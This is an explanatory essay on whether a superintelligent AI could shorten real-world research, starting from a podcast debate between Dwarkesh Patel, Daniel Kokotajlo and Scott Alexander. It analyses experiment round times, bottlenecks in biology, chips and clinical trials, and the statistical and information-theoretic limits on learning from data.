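# Would superintelligent AI learn faster from real-world experiments than human firms do?

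## The question: one year or ten?

Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning on the job. Forecasters who expect it soon disagree about how quickly it would change the physical world, for example by filling factories with new robots or hospitals with new medicines. Engineers and scientists mostly find out whether a motor or a drug works by making it and testing it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how fast a superintelligence would learn from such tests, compared with the companies and laboratories that run them today.

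In April 2025, Dwarkesh Patel argued about this with Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, an episode of his podcast. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who directs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, and Alexander is a blogger. Both had worked on *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI overtakes humans at everything by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo asked Patel to imagine an army of superintelligences in early 2028 and an American president keen to put them to work. He asked when automated factories would be building robots, and robots building more factories, so that everything would keep running even if all humans died. Patel said he would need to think about the numbers, then guessed "maybe 2040". Kokotajlo rounded that to ten years and contrasted it with his own estimate of one year.

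Both guesses assume political support, which Kokotajlo had written into the question, and superintelligence. Patel's ten years is therefore his guess at the pace of industry with superintelligent help. All three speakers also accept that the AIs would start without hands-on know-how. The AIs would have to acquire it by making things in many factories and laboratories and learning from what went wrong, and the speakers disagree about how long that would take.

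Nobody in the conversation was firmly committed to his number. Kokotajlo thought it could take several years or less than one, and he was much less sure how soon cancer cures or nanotechnology would follow the robots. Alexander gave only about a 20% chance that events would move as fast as they do in the scenario. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that he was sceptical of the step behind the one-year figure, which shortens a three-year wartime factory conversion to one year. The scenario calls for a million robots a month, 24 times the present ceiling for humanoid robots, which Epoch AI, a research group, puts at roughly 500,000 a year because of the limited supply of high-precision reducers (a kind of gearing). However, the scenario's robots need not all be humanoid, and Epoch AI expects the ceiling to rise.

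### Why software would move first

In an intelligence explosion, AI improves AI research, so AI capabilities rise faster and faster. It is a software intelligence explosion if better algorithms and data alone drive the process while hardware stays roughly fixed. In an industrial explosion, automated factories and robots build more factories and robots, so production accelerates. Forethought, a research organisation, estimates that a self-replicating economy could double about once a year.

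MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give roughly even odds that the software version fizzles out. Progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles software performance, many times in a row. Otherwise each generation of AI improves the next by less than its predecessor did, and progress slows.

AI research suits such a loop because its experiments are computer programs. An AI researcher can think up a change to a training method, write the code, launch the run and read the result without anything leaving the data centre. Kokotajlo argued that most of the facts such a researcher needs, like whether a new architecture works, can be found on the company's own servers. Experiments still have to wait for computing power. The scenario tracks the pace of research with a progress multiplier. According to the text that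 Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI, with the time for running experiments already counted. The scenario's guess is a multiplier of about 25 once AIs of top human standard do all the research.

A factory or a biology laboratory is a different sort of place to do research. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, list among the limits on any superintelligence that the physical world runs in real time. Where a simulation is not precise enough, as with living organisms or whole economies, the experiment takes as long as it takes, and building things costs time and energy too. MacAskill and Moorhouse accordingly expect the largest speed-ups in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and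 smaller ones in drug development and high-energy physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. (They still think it more likely than not that AI would bring a century's worth of technological progress within a decade, partly because the fast fields can carry the average.)

If this is right, superintelligence will arrive in a world that has otherwise barely changed. Alexander pictures a data centre full of superintelligences in a world with ordinary factories, regulations and construction times. Kokotajlo repeated in a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that AI companies will automate their own research first and run into real-world bottlenecks afterwards.

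Forecasts of the start date have changed since. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November forecast from Kokotajlo's group, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) draw on an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that AI progress at the AI company Anthropic is now about twice as fast as it historically was, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. All of them now think that a company will likely have AI researchers in 2027 that it would prefer to the best human team, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Patel has also updated and now expects superintelligence by 2030. These forecasts concern the start date and don't settle whether the period that follows will last one year or ten.

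### Copies, speed and learning

Kokotajlo gave Patel three reasons why a year is plausible. There would be something like a million superintelligences, which he considered comparable to the existing scientific workforce. They would think perhaps 50 or 100 times as fast as people. And each would learn more from an experiment than the best human could. He called this last advantage the biggest, and the case for one year depends on it, because even a million fast thinkers would run out of useful work while they waited for experimental results.

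A researcher who thinks 50 times as fast as a person gets through about a year of thought in a week, but the cells in the incubator grow no faster. The technology writer Kevin Kelly has long pressed this objection against those who expect thinking alone to transform science. Extra thought helps until the plan is ready and the analysis is done, and after that the researcher has to wait for the experiment like everyone else.

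Extra copies meet a similar limit. If a million researchers share one test rig, and nobody can design the second prototype until the first has broken, most of them have nothing to work on. Patel made a version of this argument about AI research itself. His contacts at the leading companies told him that perhaps 20 to 30 people on a core team find the important improvements in training. If headcount were holding progress back, he reasoned, Google would have moved its cleverest staff from other teams onto that one. Kokotajlo largely agreed. In his own model, he assumes massive diminishing returns to more minds in parallel, and that extra thinking speed is nearly worthless beyond about 90 times human speed. As a result, hundreds of thousands of AI researchers, each thinking dozens of times faster than a person, produce a multiplier of only 25. Computing power for experiments remains scarce in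 the model, as does skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.

If the benefits of extra copies and speed level off in a data centre, where experiments are software, they should level off sooner in a workshop. Both would still help there. Alexander pointed out that a rocket has about 10,000 parts in its supply chain and that a separate copy could work full-time on improving each one. If somebody builds the laboratories, copies could also direct many of them at once. But neither advantage changes how much anyone learns from a given test.

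If each test takes a superintelligence as long as it takes anyone else, and each test must wait for the one before, then finishing ten years of work in one means learning enough from a tenth as many tests. Kokotajlo described this advantage as "a mind that needs less doing to achieve the same amount of learning". He regards learning by doing (improvement that comes from making and using things, not from separate research) as a skill that some people have more of than others, and that a superintelligence would have more of than any person.

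By definition, a superintelligent AI learns better than the best human, but that could mean needing 5% fewer tests or 95% fewer. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar, under which a superintelligence outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Their definition already includes a tenfold speed-up, so it cannot be evidence that the speed-up would occur.

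Kokotajlo's evidence was that small AI companies with a clear vision and a few excellent researchers have repeatedly beaten giants that ran many more experiments. This is decent evidence that good judgement can make up for running fewer experiments, but it comes from software, where tests are quickest and cheapest. Nobody in the conversation had comparable evidence for robots or medicines.

Patel's doubts came from the history of invention. People built steam engines before anyone had a theory of thermodynamics, and the ideas behind modern AI couldn't be put to full use until the video game industry had paid for suitable chips. He asked what a million superintelligences could have done about cancer in the 1960s. If the cure requires a detailed computer simulation of a cell, they would first have had to work through decades of chip manufacturing, even if they learned more from each cancer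 experiment. Alexander answered that there may be several routes to a cure, and that the AIs would look for the one with the fewest obstacles. He may well be right about some technologies and wrong about others, because the answer depends on how many separate things have to exist before a given technology can be built.

The two sides discussed a thought experiment in which modern people are sent back to ancient Rome, knowing roughly what an industrial revolution involves but never having built an engine. Without such help, the industrial revolution took about 2,000 years to arrive. Kokotajlo wondered whether the visitors could bring it about in 200 years, a tenfold speed-up, or in 20, a hundredfold one, and said he didn't know.

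### What "learns faster" can mean

The question is difficult partly because "learns faster" has at least three meanings. A learner can improve more per experiment (data efficiency, also called sample efficiency), more per dollar or unit of computation, or more per calendar year. It can easily be ahead of another learner on one measure and behind on the others.

Suppose two laboratories want to develop the same stronger adhesive. The first plans each test carefully and needs only 10, run one after another. Each test takes 30 days and costs $50,000, so the laboratory finishes in 300 days and spends $500,000. The second needs 100 cruder tests at $8,000 each, but it runs them 20 at a time and each batch takes 10 days, so it finishes in 50 days and spends $800,000. The first laboratory learns ten times as much per experiment and spends less, but the second has the adhesive in a sixth of the time.

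Kokotajlo's claim is about how much superintelligence would learn from each experiment. Whether that learning would take one year or ten also depends on how long tests last and how many can run at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that today's language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than humans per unit of computation. This estimate doesn't measure how many trials a future system would need to master a welding process, and a company with enough chips might accept inefficient computation to reduce the number of trials.

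Almost nobody in this dispute holds either of the two extreme positions. The first is that a superintelligence could develop new technology in days by thought alone. It would work out the right proteins, email an order to a cloud laboratory and have nanotechnology shortly afterwards. Kokotajlo mentioned such scenarios to say that his is not one of them. The second is that intelligence adds almost nothing, because people master their surroundings through generations of trial and error rather than cleverness. Patel came close to this view when he recalled interviewing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and thinking "maybe ASI is fake" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Henrich's work describes European explorers starving in places where the local people ate well. Alexander replied that the locals had a head start of some 50,000 years, and that a team of modern botanists sent to find the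 edible plants would need far less time. Patel's own guess of 2040 for a robot economy also implies that intelligence matters a good deal, since no human government plans to have one by then.

Where the answer falls between those extremes depends on how learning from experiments works. Each round of learning consists of designing an experiment, building what it needs, running it and drawing the lesson. Thinking can shorten a round only in part. A better learner gets more information from each round, up to the limit of what the measurements contain. The number of rounds needed depends on how much is learned from each one, on research taste (skill at choosing which experiments are worth running), on how many experiments can run side by side, and on how many a simulation can replace. Once a design works, learning continues on the production line, where unit cost tends to fall by a roughly constant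 fraction each time cumulative production doubles (the experience curve, or Wright's law). At every stage, the AI also needs permission from people such as the factory's owner, the patients in a trial or the regulator who signs the permit.

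## How long one round of experiment takes

The thinking in a round goes into designing the test and interpreting the results. The rest is physical work, which here includes waiting for cells to grow or for a machine to become free. If the rounds have to follow one another, the length of a project is

total time = number of rounds × (thinking time ÷ thinking speed-up + physical time ÷ physical speed-up)

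Experiments that run side by side count as one round here.

Suppose an engineering team needs 20 rounds to get a new pump working, and each round takes four weeks of thinking and six weeks of physical work. The project takes 200 weeks, or nearly four years. An AI that thinks 50 times as fast would finish each round's thinking in about half a day, but building and testing the pump would still take six weeks. The table starts with faster thinking alone, then adds two other advantages, one at a time. Its last column shows the calendar speed-up, which is the team's project time divided by the AI's.

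| Case | Rounds | Thinking per round | Physical work per round | Total | Calendar speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 20 | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | 200 weeks | 1 |
| AI thinks 50 times as fast | 20 | 0.08 weeks | 6 weeks | 122 weeks | 1.6 |
| It also needs only 4 rounds | 4 | 0.08 weeks | 6 weeks | 24 weeks | 8 |
| It also halves the physical time | 4 | 0.08 weeks | 3 weeks | 12 weeks | 16 |

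Beyond a modest speed, thinking faster saves little time. An AI that thought five times as fast as a person would get most of the benefit, cutting the project to 136 weeks. One that thought infinitely fast would still need 120 weeks, less than two weeks better than the AI in the second row. By contrast, halving the number of rounds halves the total time, whatever the other quantities are, until only one round is left.

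If the AI thought 50 times as fast as the human team but did physical work no faster, it would have to succeed within three rounds to finish the pump in a tenth of the human team's time. If it could also halve the physical time, it could take up to six rounds.

These figures depend on how the team divides its time. A team that spends nine-tenths of its time thinking could gain almost tenfold from faster thinking alone, while one that spends a tenth would gain 11% at most. Real teams also do some of their thinking while a test is running, and speeding up that part saves no time.

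### Where the physical time goes

Some of the physical time has a natural minimum, because cells grow and chemicals react only so fast. Some is spent on queueing and handling, which money and better organisation can reduce. Rules require the rest, and governments could change them. Most fields have a mixture of these delays.

The best-known minimum is in biology, where researchers have to wait for cells to grow. To study a gene, they usually need many copies of a piece of DNA, which they make by putting it into the bacterium *E. coli* and letting the bacteria multiply. According to Nahas's *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division*, this takes at least three days. The bacteria double every 20 minutes at best, so the researcher waits overnight for visible colonies and then another 24 hours for a large enough culture. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* puts the whole procedure at up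 to a week. Human cells grow much more slowly. HeLa cells, a cancer line that many laboratories use because it grows fast, double every 17 hours, and cells fresh from living tissue can take weeks to spread across a flask.

Even this minimum is not completely fixed. Nahas describes a salt-marsh bacterium, *Vibrio natriegens*, that doubles in 9.4 minutes and forms colonies in as little as six hours, compared with at least 14 hours for *E. coli*. Attempts to re-engineer existing microbes have gone less well. Researchers in South Korea gave a slow strain of *E. coli* two extra sites where DNA copying can start, which cut its doubling time from 60 minutes to 56. Another group removed all but the essential genes from a different microbe, and the latest version takes twice as long to double as its predecessors. A superintelligence might well do better, but the possible gains look closer to a factor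 of two or three than to a factor of 50.

Animal experiments involve more handling. Malina writes in *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* that a full cycle of a drug experiment in mice is nearly impossible to complete in under two to four weeks for less than $1,000. Many companies pay contract laboratories to run these experiments, and he complains that getting a price quote can take days and that locating a sample often takes several emails. These delays are administrative rather than biological. He points to one firm that sequences a small loop of DNA overnight for $15, so contractors can evidently work quickly.

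Trials in people are slower still. The whole path through clinical trials took a median of 10 years in 2025, according to *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) by IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies. The median was 8.9 years in 2024, and Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) reports that the time to enrol patients also rose, from 14.9 months to 16.3. Some of the ten years passes between trials, while sponsors decide, budget and prepare. A press release on Business Wire put these gaps at 17 months per programme in 2024, down from 32 months in 2022, and IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that they grew by three months in 2025. A programme therefore has no trial under way for about 20 months, or a sixth of the ten years.

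AI has not shortened a round of experiment so far. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compared drug programmes at small companies that used AI, mostly to design the molecule, with similar programmes that did not. The AI group had a 75% success rate in the first phase of trials, substantially better than the other group, and the two groups did about equally well in the second phase. The AI group was small, and Roland sees no effect on overall speed. Today's AI may be preventing some failed rounds without shortening each round.

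In chip factories, for example, wafers (the silicon discs that carry the chips) spend most of their time queueing for machines. A wafer is in the factory for about 12 weeks on average, or 14 to 20 weeks if the chips are advanced, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, quoted by EmbeddedRelated. Packaging and testing can add six weeks. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* (2017) gives an average of 1 to 1.5 days for each layer of the circuit, with 60 layers or more in an advanced chip.

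Factories tolerate the waiting because their machines are so expensive that owners want them busy nearly all the time, and queues form in front of busy machines. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the total time a job spends at a machine is its processing time divided by the share of time the machine is idle. A job therefore spends ten times its processing time at a machine that is idle 10% of the time, but only twice its processing time at one that is idle half the time. Real factories do better than this because they schedule their work more evenly than the model assumes. An ASML manager told Semiconductor Engineering that a factory with very low utilisation can run at raw processing speed.

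The Japanese chipmaker Rapidus promises to make its most advanced chips in 50 days, against a typical 120, and urgent batches in 15, according to van Gerven (2025), *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*. It processes wafers one at a time instead of in batches, and Tom's Hardware, in *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*, expects this to lower the throughput of some machines and make production more expensive. Rapidus had working transistors 12 days after it started its first wafers, according to Converge Digest (2025), although a transistor is much less than a finished chip. The turnaround times are still targets, according to Futurum Group's *Rapidus' IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*. If Rapidus meets them, a customer willing to pay for urgent batches could get eight rounds of chips in the time one round typically takes now.

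Durability tests are at the other extreme. Engineers rate the steel in power-station boilers by the stress it can bear for 100,000 hours, which is more than 11 years. The wait comes from how slowly the steel stretches, not from queues or paperwork.

The test itself may take up only a small part of a round, as it does with rocket prototypes. SpaceX flew its Starship rocket 11 times between April 2023 and October 2025, about once every 13 weeks, with gaps ranging from 37 to 212 days. Even the longest flights lasted little more than an hour. The rest of the time went into building and modifying vehicles, investigating failures and getting licences. Before the fifth flight, in October 2024, SpaceX complained that the rocket had been ready since early August, so roughly two months of that four-month gap may have been spent waiting for permission to fly.

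If thinking took no time at all, a year would have room for the following numbers of rounds, one after another.

| Experiment | Physical time per round | Rounds in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Copying DNA in *E. coli* | 3 days | about 120 |
| Drug experiment in mice | 2 to 4 weeks | 13 to 26 |
| Advanced chip, urgent batch (Rapidus's target) | 15 days | 24 |
| Starship test flight | 13 weeks | 4 |
| Advanced chip, typical | 120 days | 3 |
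| Drug, all clinical trials | 10 years | none |
| Boiler steel, full-length test | 11 years | none |

A one-year forecast is therefore much more plausible for some technologies than for others. Robot experiments don't require growing cells or recruiting patients, so a round probably takes closer to the time needed for rockets than for medicines. Many robot parts should be quicker to test than a rocket. Kokotajlo is likewise less confident about cancer cures than about robot factories.

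### Thinkism

Kelly (2008), in *Thinkism*, uses the title word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve scientific problems. He was responding to forecasts of nanotechnology within days. He argues that no amount of thought about the existing literature would reveal how a cell ages, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Producing them requires experiments on living things, which take years, months or at least days. He makes the same point about physics, where researchers a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider. In his view, simulations don't remove the difficulty, because people must still check a simulated cell against a real one, at the speed of the real cell.

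This is a strong argument against change within days but a weak one against change within a few years, and Kelly hardly uses it against the latter. He agrees that a super AI would speed up science and hopes the speedup would be significant. He also says that immortality would take "many generations of experiments on living organisms", which is a claim about the number of rounds. He gives no reason to think that a much better experimenter would need as many rounds as people do.

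Michael Anissimov, a writer on futurism, replied in *Think Twice* (2013) that an AI could run experiments faster and more efficiently, run more of them in parallel, and choose more useful ones. He suggested that a higher intelligence might learn as much from ten experiments as a lesser one learns from a thousand. Part of his evidence is that people have often been slow to use what they had. He argued that the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first historic flight was in 1783. Lenses also existed for more than two thousand years before anyone used one to see a cell.

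He also gave examples of better apparatus, such as a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. With better sensors, he added, ten cells might be enough for an experiment that now takes a million. Most of these advantages increase how much one can learn from a round without shortening it. If the cells need two days to respond to a drug, testing 1,536 compounds takes two days, just as testing one does. Smaller apparatus can shorten a round, for instance because ten cells take less time to grow than a million. A culture that starts from one cell needs a little over three doublings to reach ten cells and about 20 to reach a million, so with HeLa cells the saving would be around 12 days.

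Anissimov cites the Second World War as evidence that research can speed up, crediting it with radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers within six years. He guesses that innovation ran three to four times faster than before the war, but admits that the figure is subjective. It is also generous, since Britain had working radar stations and Germany had flown a jet before the war began. Still, wartime governments got results sooner by spending heavily on people and equipment, and a government with superintelligent advisers could do that too.

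His reply wrongly suggests that a superintelligence might measure its calendar in microseconds instead of months. That is true of its thoughts, but in the pump example it would just mean that the AI experienced each six-week wait as enormously long. When Anissimov posted *Think Twice* on the forum LessWrong, one reader similarly argued that as civilisation accelerates, its slowest parts will hold it back. The reader gave the example of particle accelerators, which have not improved nearly as steadily or rapidly as computer chips.

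### Limits that last and limits that don't

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses an idea from economics to try to specify what limits intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Similarly, he argues, a world with plenty of intelligence will run short of something else, and he lists five candidates.

The first is the speed of the outside world, which is the physical time in the formula. He adds that many experiments must build on earlier ones, so a project like a cancer cure may have a minimum length that no intelligence can reduce. The second is the need for data. Particle physicists already have more theories than they can test with their accelerators, and greater intelligence would do little for them except get a bigger accelerator built sooner. The third is intrinsic complexity. Small errors grow exponentially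 in a chaotic system, so even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than people can now. The fourth is constraints from humans, such as legal requirements for clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits. The fifth is physical laws, which he regards as absolute.

Kelly treats the pace of the world as more or less fixed, but Amodei thinks much of it is fixed only in the short run. An AI that has to wait for animal experiments can spend the time developing a method that gets the same answers from cells in a dish. It can also design instruments to collect missing data and help improve the clinical trial system. Amodei therefore expects such limits to hold AI back heavily at first, but less over time as it finds more ways around them.

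How much this helps depends on how long the workaround takes to develop, because a new method needs its own rounds of experiment. The Large Hadron Collider took nearly 14 years from approval to its first beam. Suppose the pump-building AI could take 26 weeks to build a test rig that halves the physical time of each round. The rig would save 60 weeks on the 20-round project, far more than it took to build. An AI that needs only four rounds would save just 12 weeks, so it should build the rig only if several projects can share it, which they probably could in a large industrial programme. Ten years would leave time to develop many such methods and benefit from them. Within one year, most of the work would have to use equipment and methods that exist at the start or take only weeks to develop.

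Several readers thought Amodei was too cautious. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one objected that he appears to assume a million AIs that are a bit smarter than the smartest humans and perhaps 100 times faster, and that stay at that level for five to ten years. The commenter saw no argument for why progress would stop there. Another reader pointed to a footnote in which Amodei says that AI will probably go on to build better AI, but that the effect will be smaller than people imagine because factors other than intelligence will set the limits. This reader disagreed, and asked how anyone could be confident that we couldn't speed up or get around most of those bottlenecks with many times more intellectual labour than civilisation has ever spent on any topic.

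The objection matters here because Amodei's AI is weaker than what this debate calls a superintelligence. A more capable AI might need fewer rounds or find ways to shorten the physical part, and Amodei offers no calculation to show that it couldn't. One commenter argued that human-like robots alone could make real-life experiments at least ten times faster than relying on human hands. That seems possible for laboratory handling, but much less plausible where the time goes into growing cells or following patients, which robots would not speed up.

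The objectors are probably right that tricks nobody has thought of yet will overcome some of today's limits. But those tricks may not arrive within the first year, and Amodei's claim that some learning takes an "irreducible" number of rounds would still hold even if many were found.

### How people already shorten a round

People have long found ways to shorten the physical part of an experiment, and a superintelligence would start with these methods. Most of them test something slightly different from what the researcher wanted to know.

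Manufacturers can shorten ageing tests by using heat. Chemical reactions run faster at higher temperatures, and a common rule of thumb is that their speed doubles with every 10°C. If a plastic package has to last a year on a shelf at 25°C, a manufacturer can test it at 55°C instead. Three doublings make the ageing eight times as fast, so the test takes about six and a half weeks. The rule works only if the heat speeds up the same process that would spoil the package on the shelf. At a high enough temperature, the plastic may soften or decompose in ways it never would at 25°C, so careful manufacturers run the slow test as well.

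Makers of boiler steel similarly test samples at higher temperatures or stresses and extrapolate to 100,000 hours. In the 2000s Japan lowered the permitted stresses for several high-chromium steels because longer tests had shown that the extrapolations were too optimistic. The steel's structure was changing slowly, and the short tests had ended before the change did much damage. A superintelligence with a better theory of steel might have predicted this. It would still have needed some evidence that its theory was right about slow changes, and the quickest source would have been samples that had already spent years in service.

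Medicine's version of the shortcut is the surrogate endpoint, an early sign that researchers measure in place of the outcome they care about. Cancer researchers, for example, may record whether a tumour shrinks instead of waiting to see how long patients live. This can take years off a trial, but a treatment can improve the surrogate and still harm patients. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because survivors with such heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that two of these drugs more than doubled the death rate. Of the 755 patients given one of them, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

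Amodei puts a good deal of hope in surrogate measures for ageing, where the real outcome takes decades to observe. He guesses that the most important need is a set of reliable biological markers that a drug cannot improve without slowing ageing itself. To establish such markers, researchers have to compare them with how long people live and, ideally, with what happens when a treatment changes them. Old studies with stored blood samples could provide some of this evidence immediately, but not the effects of a drug that nobody has taken yet.

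More effective drugs can be tested in shorter trials. Amodei argues that much of the slowness of trials comes from having to measure drugs that barely work, and the statistics support this. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to one over the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter of the patients. At the same rate of recruitment, a 16-month enrolment period would shrink to four months. This may be the most attractive of these shortcuts because it makes the main result only slightly less reliable, but a smaller trial is less likely to catch rare side effects.

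The Covid vaccine programmes saved time mainly by overlapping steps that normally follow one another. Pfizer and BioNTech merged the second and third phases of their trial and began the merged phase in July 2020, less than three months after the first American volunteers received a dose. Manufacturers produced vaccine before they knew whether it worked, and regulators reviewed results as they came in. Amodei says approval took nine months and arguably should have taken about two.

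Overlapping steps mainly costs money, because a company that prepares the next step before the last one has succeeded will sometimes have to throw the work away. It also left people not knowing how long the vaccine's protection would last. American regulators asked for a median of two months' follow-up after the final dose, which was only enough to show that the vaccine worked. If the vaccine had been approved two months after the programme began, even a volunteer who had the first Pfizer dose on the opening day would have had only about five weeks of follow-up after the second, because the doses were three weeks apart.

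## How much one experiment can teach

The fast-thinking AI could finish the pump in a tenth of the human team's time only if it succeeded within three rounds instead of 20. The most direct way to do that is to learn more from each round. Nobody knows how data-efficient a superintelligence would be, but information theory limits how much any learner can get from a test, and people often learn far less than that limit allows.

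A test that can only pass or fail yields at most one bit of information, enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. Suppose that exactly one of a million possible battery coatings works, and that all of them seem equally likely at the start. Perfectly chosen tests would each rule out half of the remaining coatings, leaving only one after 20 tests. No method can identify the right coating in fewer than about 20 pass-or-fail tests on average. Trying the coatings one at a time would take about half a million tests on average, or 25,000 times as many.

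The 20-test search works only if each test splits the remaining candidates in half, and sometimes nobody can devise such tests. A six-digit combination lock has a million possible codes, and each wrong code rules out only itself. The first attempt yields about 0.00002 bits of information on average. A superintelligence that could only enter codes and pull the handle would need half a million attempts on average, just like anyone else. If it could feel each of the six wheels click into place, it would need at most 60 attempts.

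Most engineering problems fall between the lock and the perfect search in difficulty. An engineer whose pump cracks near the inlet learns something about every design with a similar inlet, but only if she understands why it cracked. With a better theory, she could rule out more designs after the same failure. She can also measure more than success or failure. A gauge with about 1,000 distinguishable readings can yield up to ten bits per reading, so two readings could in principle provide as much information as 20 pass-or-fail tests. They rarely do, because an engineer can usually predict roughly what the gauge will show.

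Prior knowledge shortens the list before testing begins. If chemistry rules out all but 1,000 of the million coatings, ten well-chosen tests are enough.

A superintelligence's possible advantage over human engineers is the gap between the number of tests they run and the minimum a problem requires. If a problem needs at least 20 tests and engineers now run 2,000, a better learner could cut the number by as much as a factor of 100, but if they run 40, it could at most halve it. The gap is hard to estimate for something like a robot hand, because nobody can list all the possible designs or say how likely each one was to work before it was tested.

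### Noise

Many experiments give a slightly different result each time, so researchers have to repeat them. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 1.5 points on average, while readings vary from person to person with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15 points. The effect is then 0.1 standard deviations. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power, and a risk of no more than 5% of announcing an effect that doesn't exist. If one group takes the drug and another takes a placebo, the number of people needed in each is

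2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,570

where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. A more intelligent statistician could not get the same reliability from fewer readings of this kind, because comparing the two averages already uses everything the readings contain about the drug. (This assumes that the readings follow a bell curve and that the statistician knows nothing else about the patients.)

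A more intelligent researcher could, however, run a different experiment.

| Experiment | People needed in total |
|---|---|
| Two groups, effect of 0.1 standard deviations | 3,140 |
| Two groups, with the signal doubled relative to the noise | 785 |
| Everyone takes the drug and the placebo in turn | 470 |
| Two groups, to pick the better treatment with an 80% chance of being right | 280 |

Doubling the signal reduces each group to about 390 people. A stronger dose or a cuff that takes dozens of readings a day instead of one might achieve this. The third design compares each person with themselves, which removes most of the variation between people. The figure assumes a correlation of 0.7 between a person's two readings. The design works only if the drug's effect wears off, so it couldn't be used to test a vaccine.

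The last row matters most for factories. An engineer choosing between two welding settings can act on much weaker evidence than a drug regulator would accept, if a wrong choice costs little and is easy to reverse. She then needs only about an eleventh of the data, and this reduction doesn't depend on greater intelligence.

Statisticians have known about these designs for decades, and well-run laboratories already use them. A superintelligence would have to gain its advantage mainly from stronger interventions, better instruments, or enough prior knowledge to test only large effects. It would still need a lot of data to detect small effects.

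### Three frames of a falling apple

The strongest case that a superintelligence could manage with very little data is a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to flicker, transmitting one bit per second, and after a month and a half the roughly 4.2 million bits form a single picture of another universe with different physics. Another picture arrives every ten years. Scientists spend each decade thinking, and by the fourth picture they have learned most of what they can from the series about how objects move there. Much later, humanity uses its understanding of the senders to escape into their world and build nanomachines there. By then, only three days have passed for the senders since they began talking to us.

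Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information available to his senses. He claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of an apple falling, though perhaps not as the hypothesis it considered most likely. He accepts that one bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, but he complains that people who hear that a limit exists assume it must be near the level they are used to.

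He is right that the existence of a ceiling isn't evidence that people are close to it. A count of bits also supports him. The equations of general relativity would probably fit into a few thousand bits, and one picture in the story has about a thousand times as many.

However, the bits have to bear on the question. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, points out that once a video has shown an apple falling at a constant acceleration, the 21st frame adds very little to the first 20. The attraction between two apples half a metre apart is less than three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. On video, the apples fall side by side rather than towards each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. A camera in an accelerating spaceship could record the same pictures. To measure the attraction between objects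 in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish had to build a delicate balance with lead balls of about 160 kg and shield it from draughts. Telling general relativity apart from Newton's theory is even harder. One of the main clues was a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century.

Yudkowsky's list of limits covers this objection, since it includes the rule that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. He also claimed only that the superintelligence would be considering general relativity, while titotal mostly attacks the stronger claim that it could work out that the theory was true, so both could be right. A brilliant mind might list the correct theory among many others and have no way to choose between them without a telescope. Similarly, an engineer with a list of promising designs could skip a great many rounds of building and testing, but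 would still need to build some of the designs.

A real superintelligence would start with every published measurement instead of three frames of an apple. In the story, the humans read a few of the aliens' physics papers and learn more from the experiments than the aliens had. This part of the plot seems the most realistic to methodical readers, and there are human precedents. Patel mentioned a researcher who noticed from existing knowledge that magnesium deficiency affects the brain in ways that resemble migraine, and who suggested magnesium supplements as a treatment. The idea required no new experiment, but testing the supplements did, and data on headaches are noisy.

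### Learning to drive

Critics of fast forecasts often cite self-driving cars as a case where AI needed an enormous amount of experience. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare them with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software could drive in more realistic conditions and so produce better data for improving the software. But this took more than two decades, because safety limited how much each round could expand on the last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever mistakes are costly and simulation is difficult. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan wrote that learning from the internet is over and that AI now has to learn by doing.

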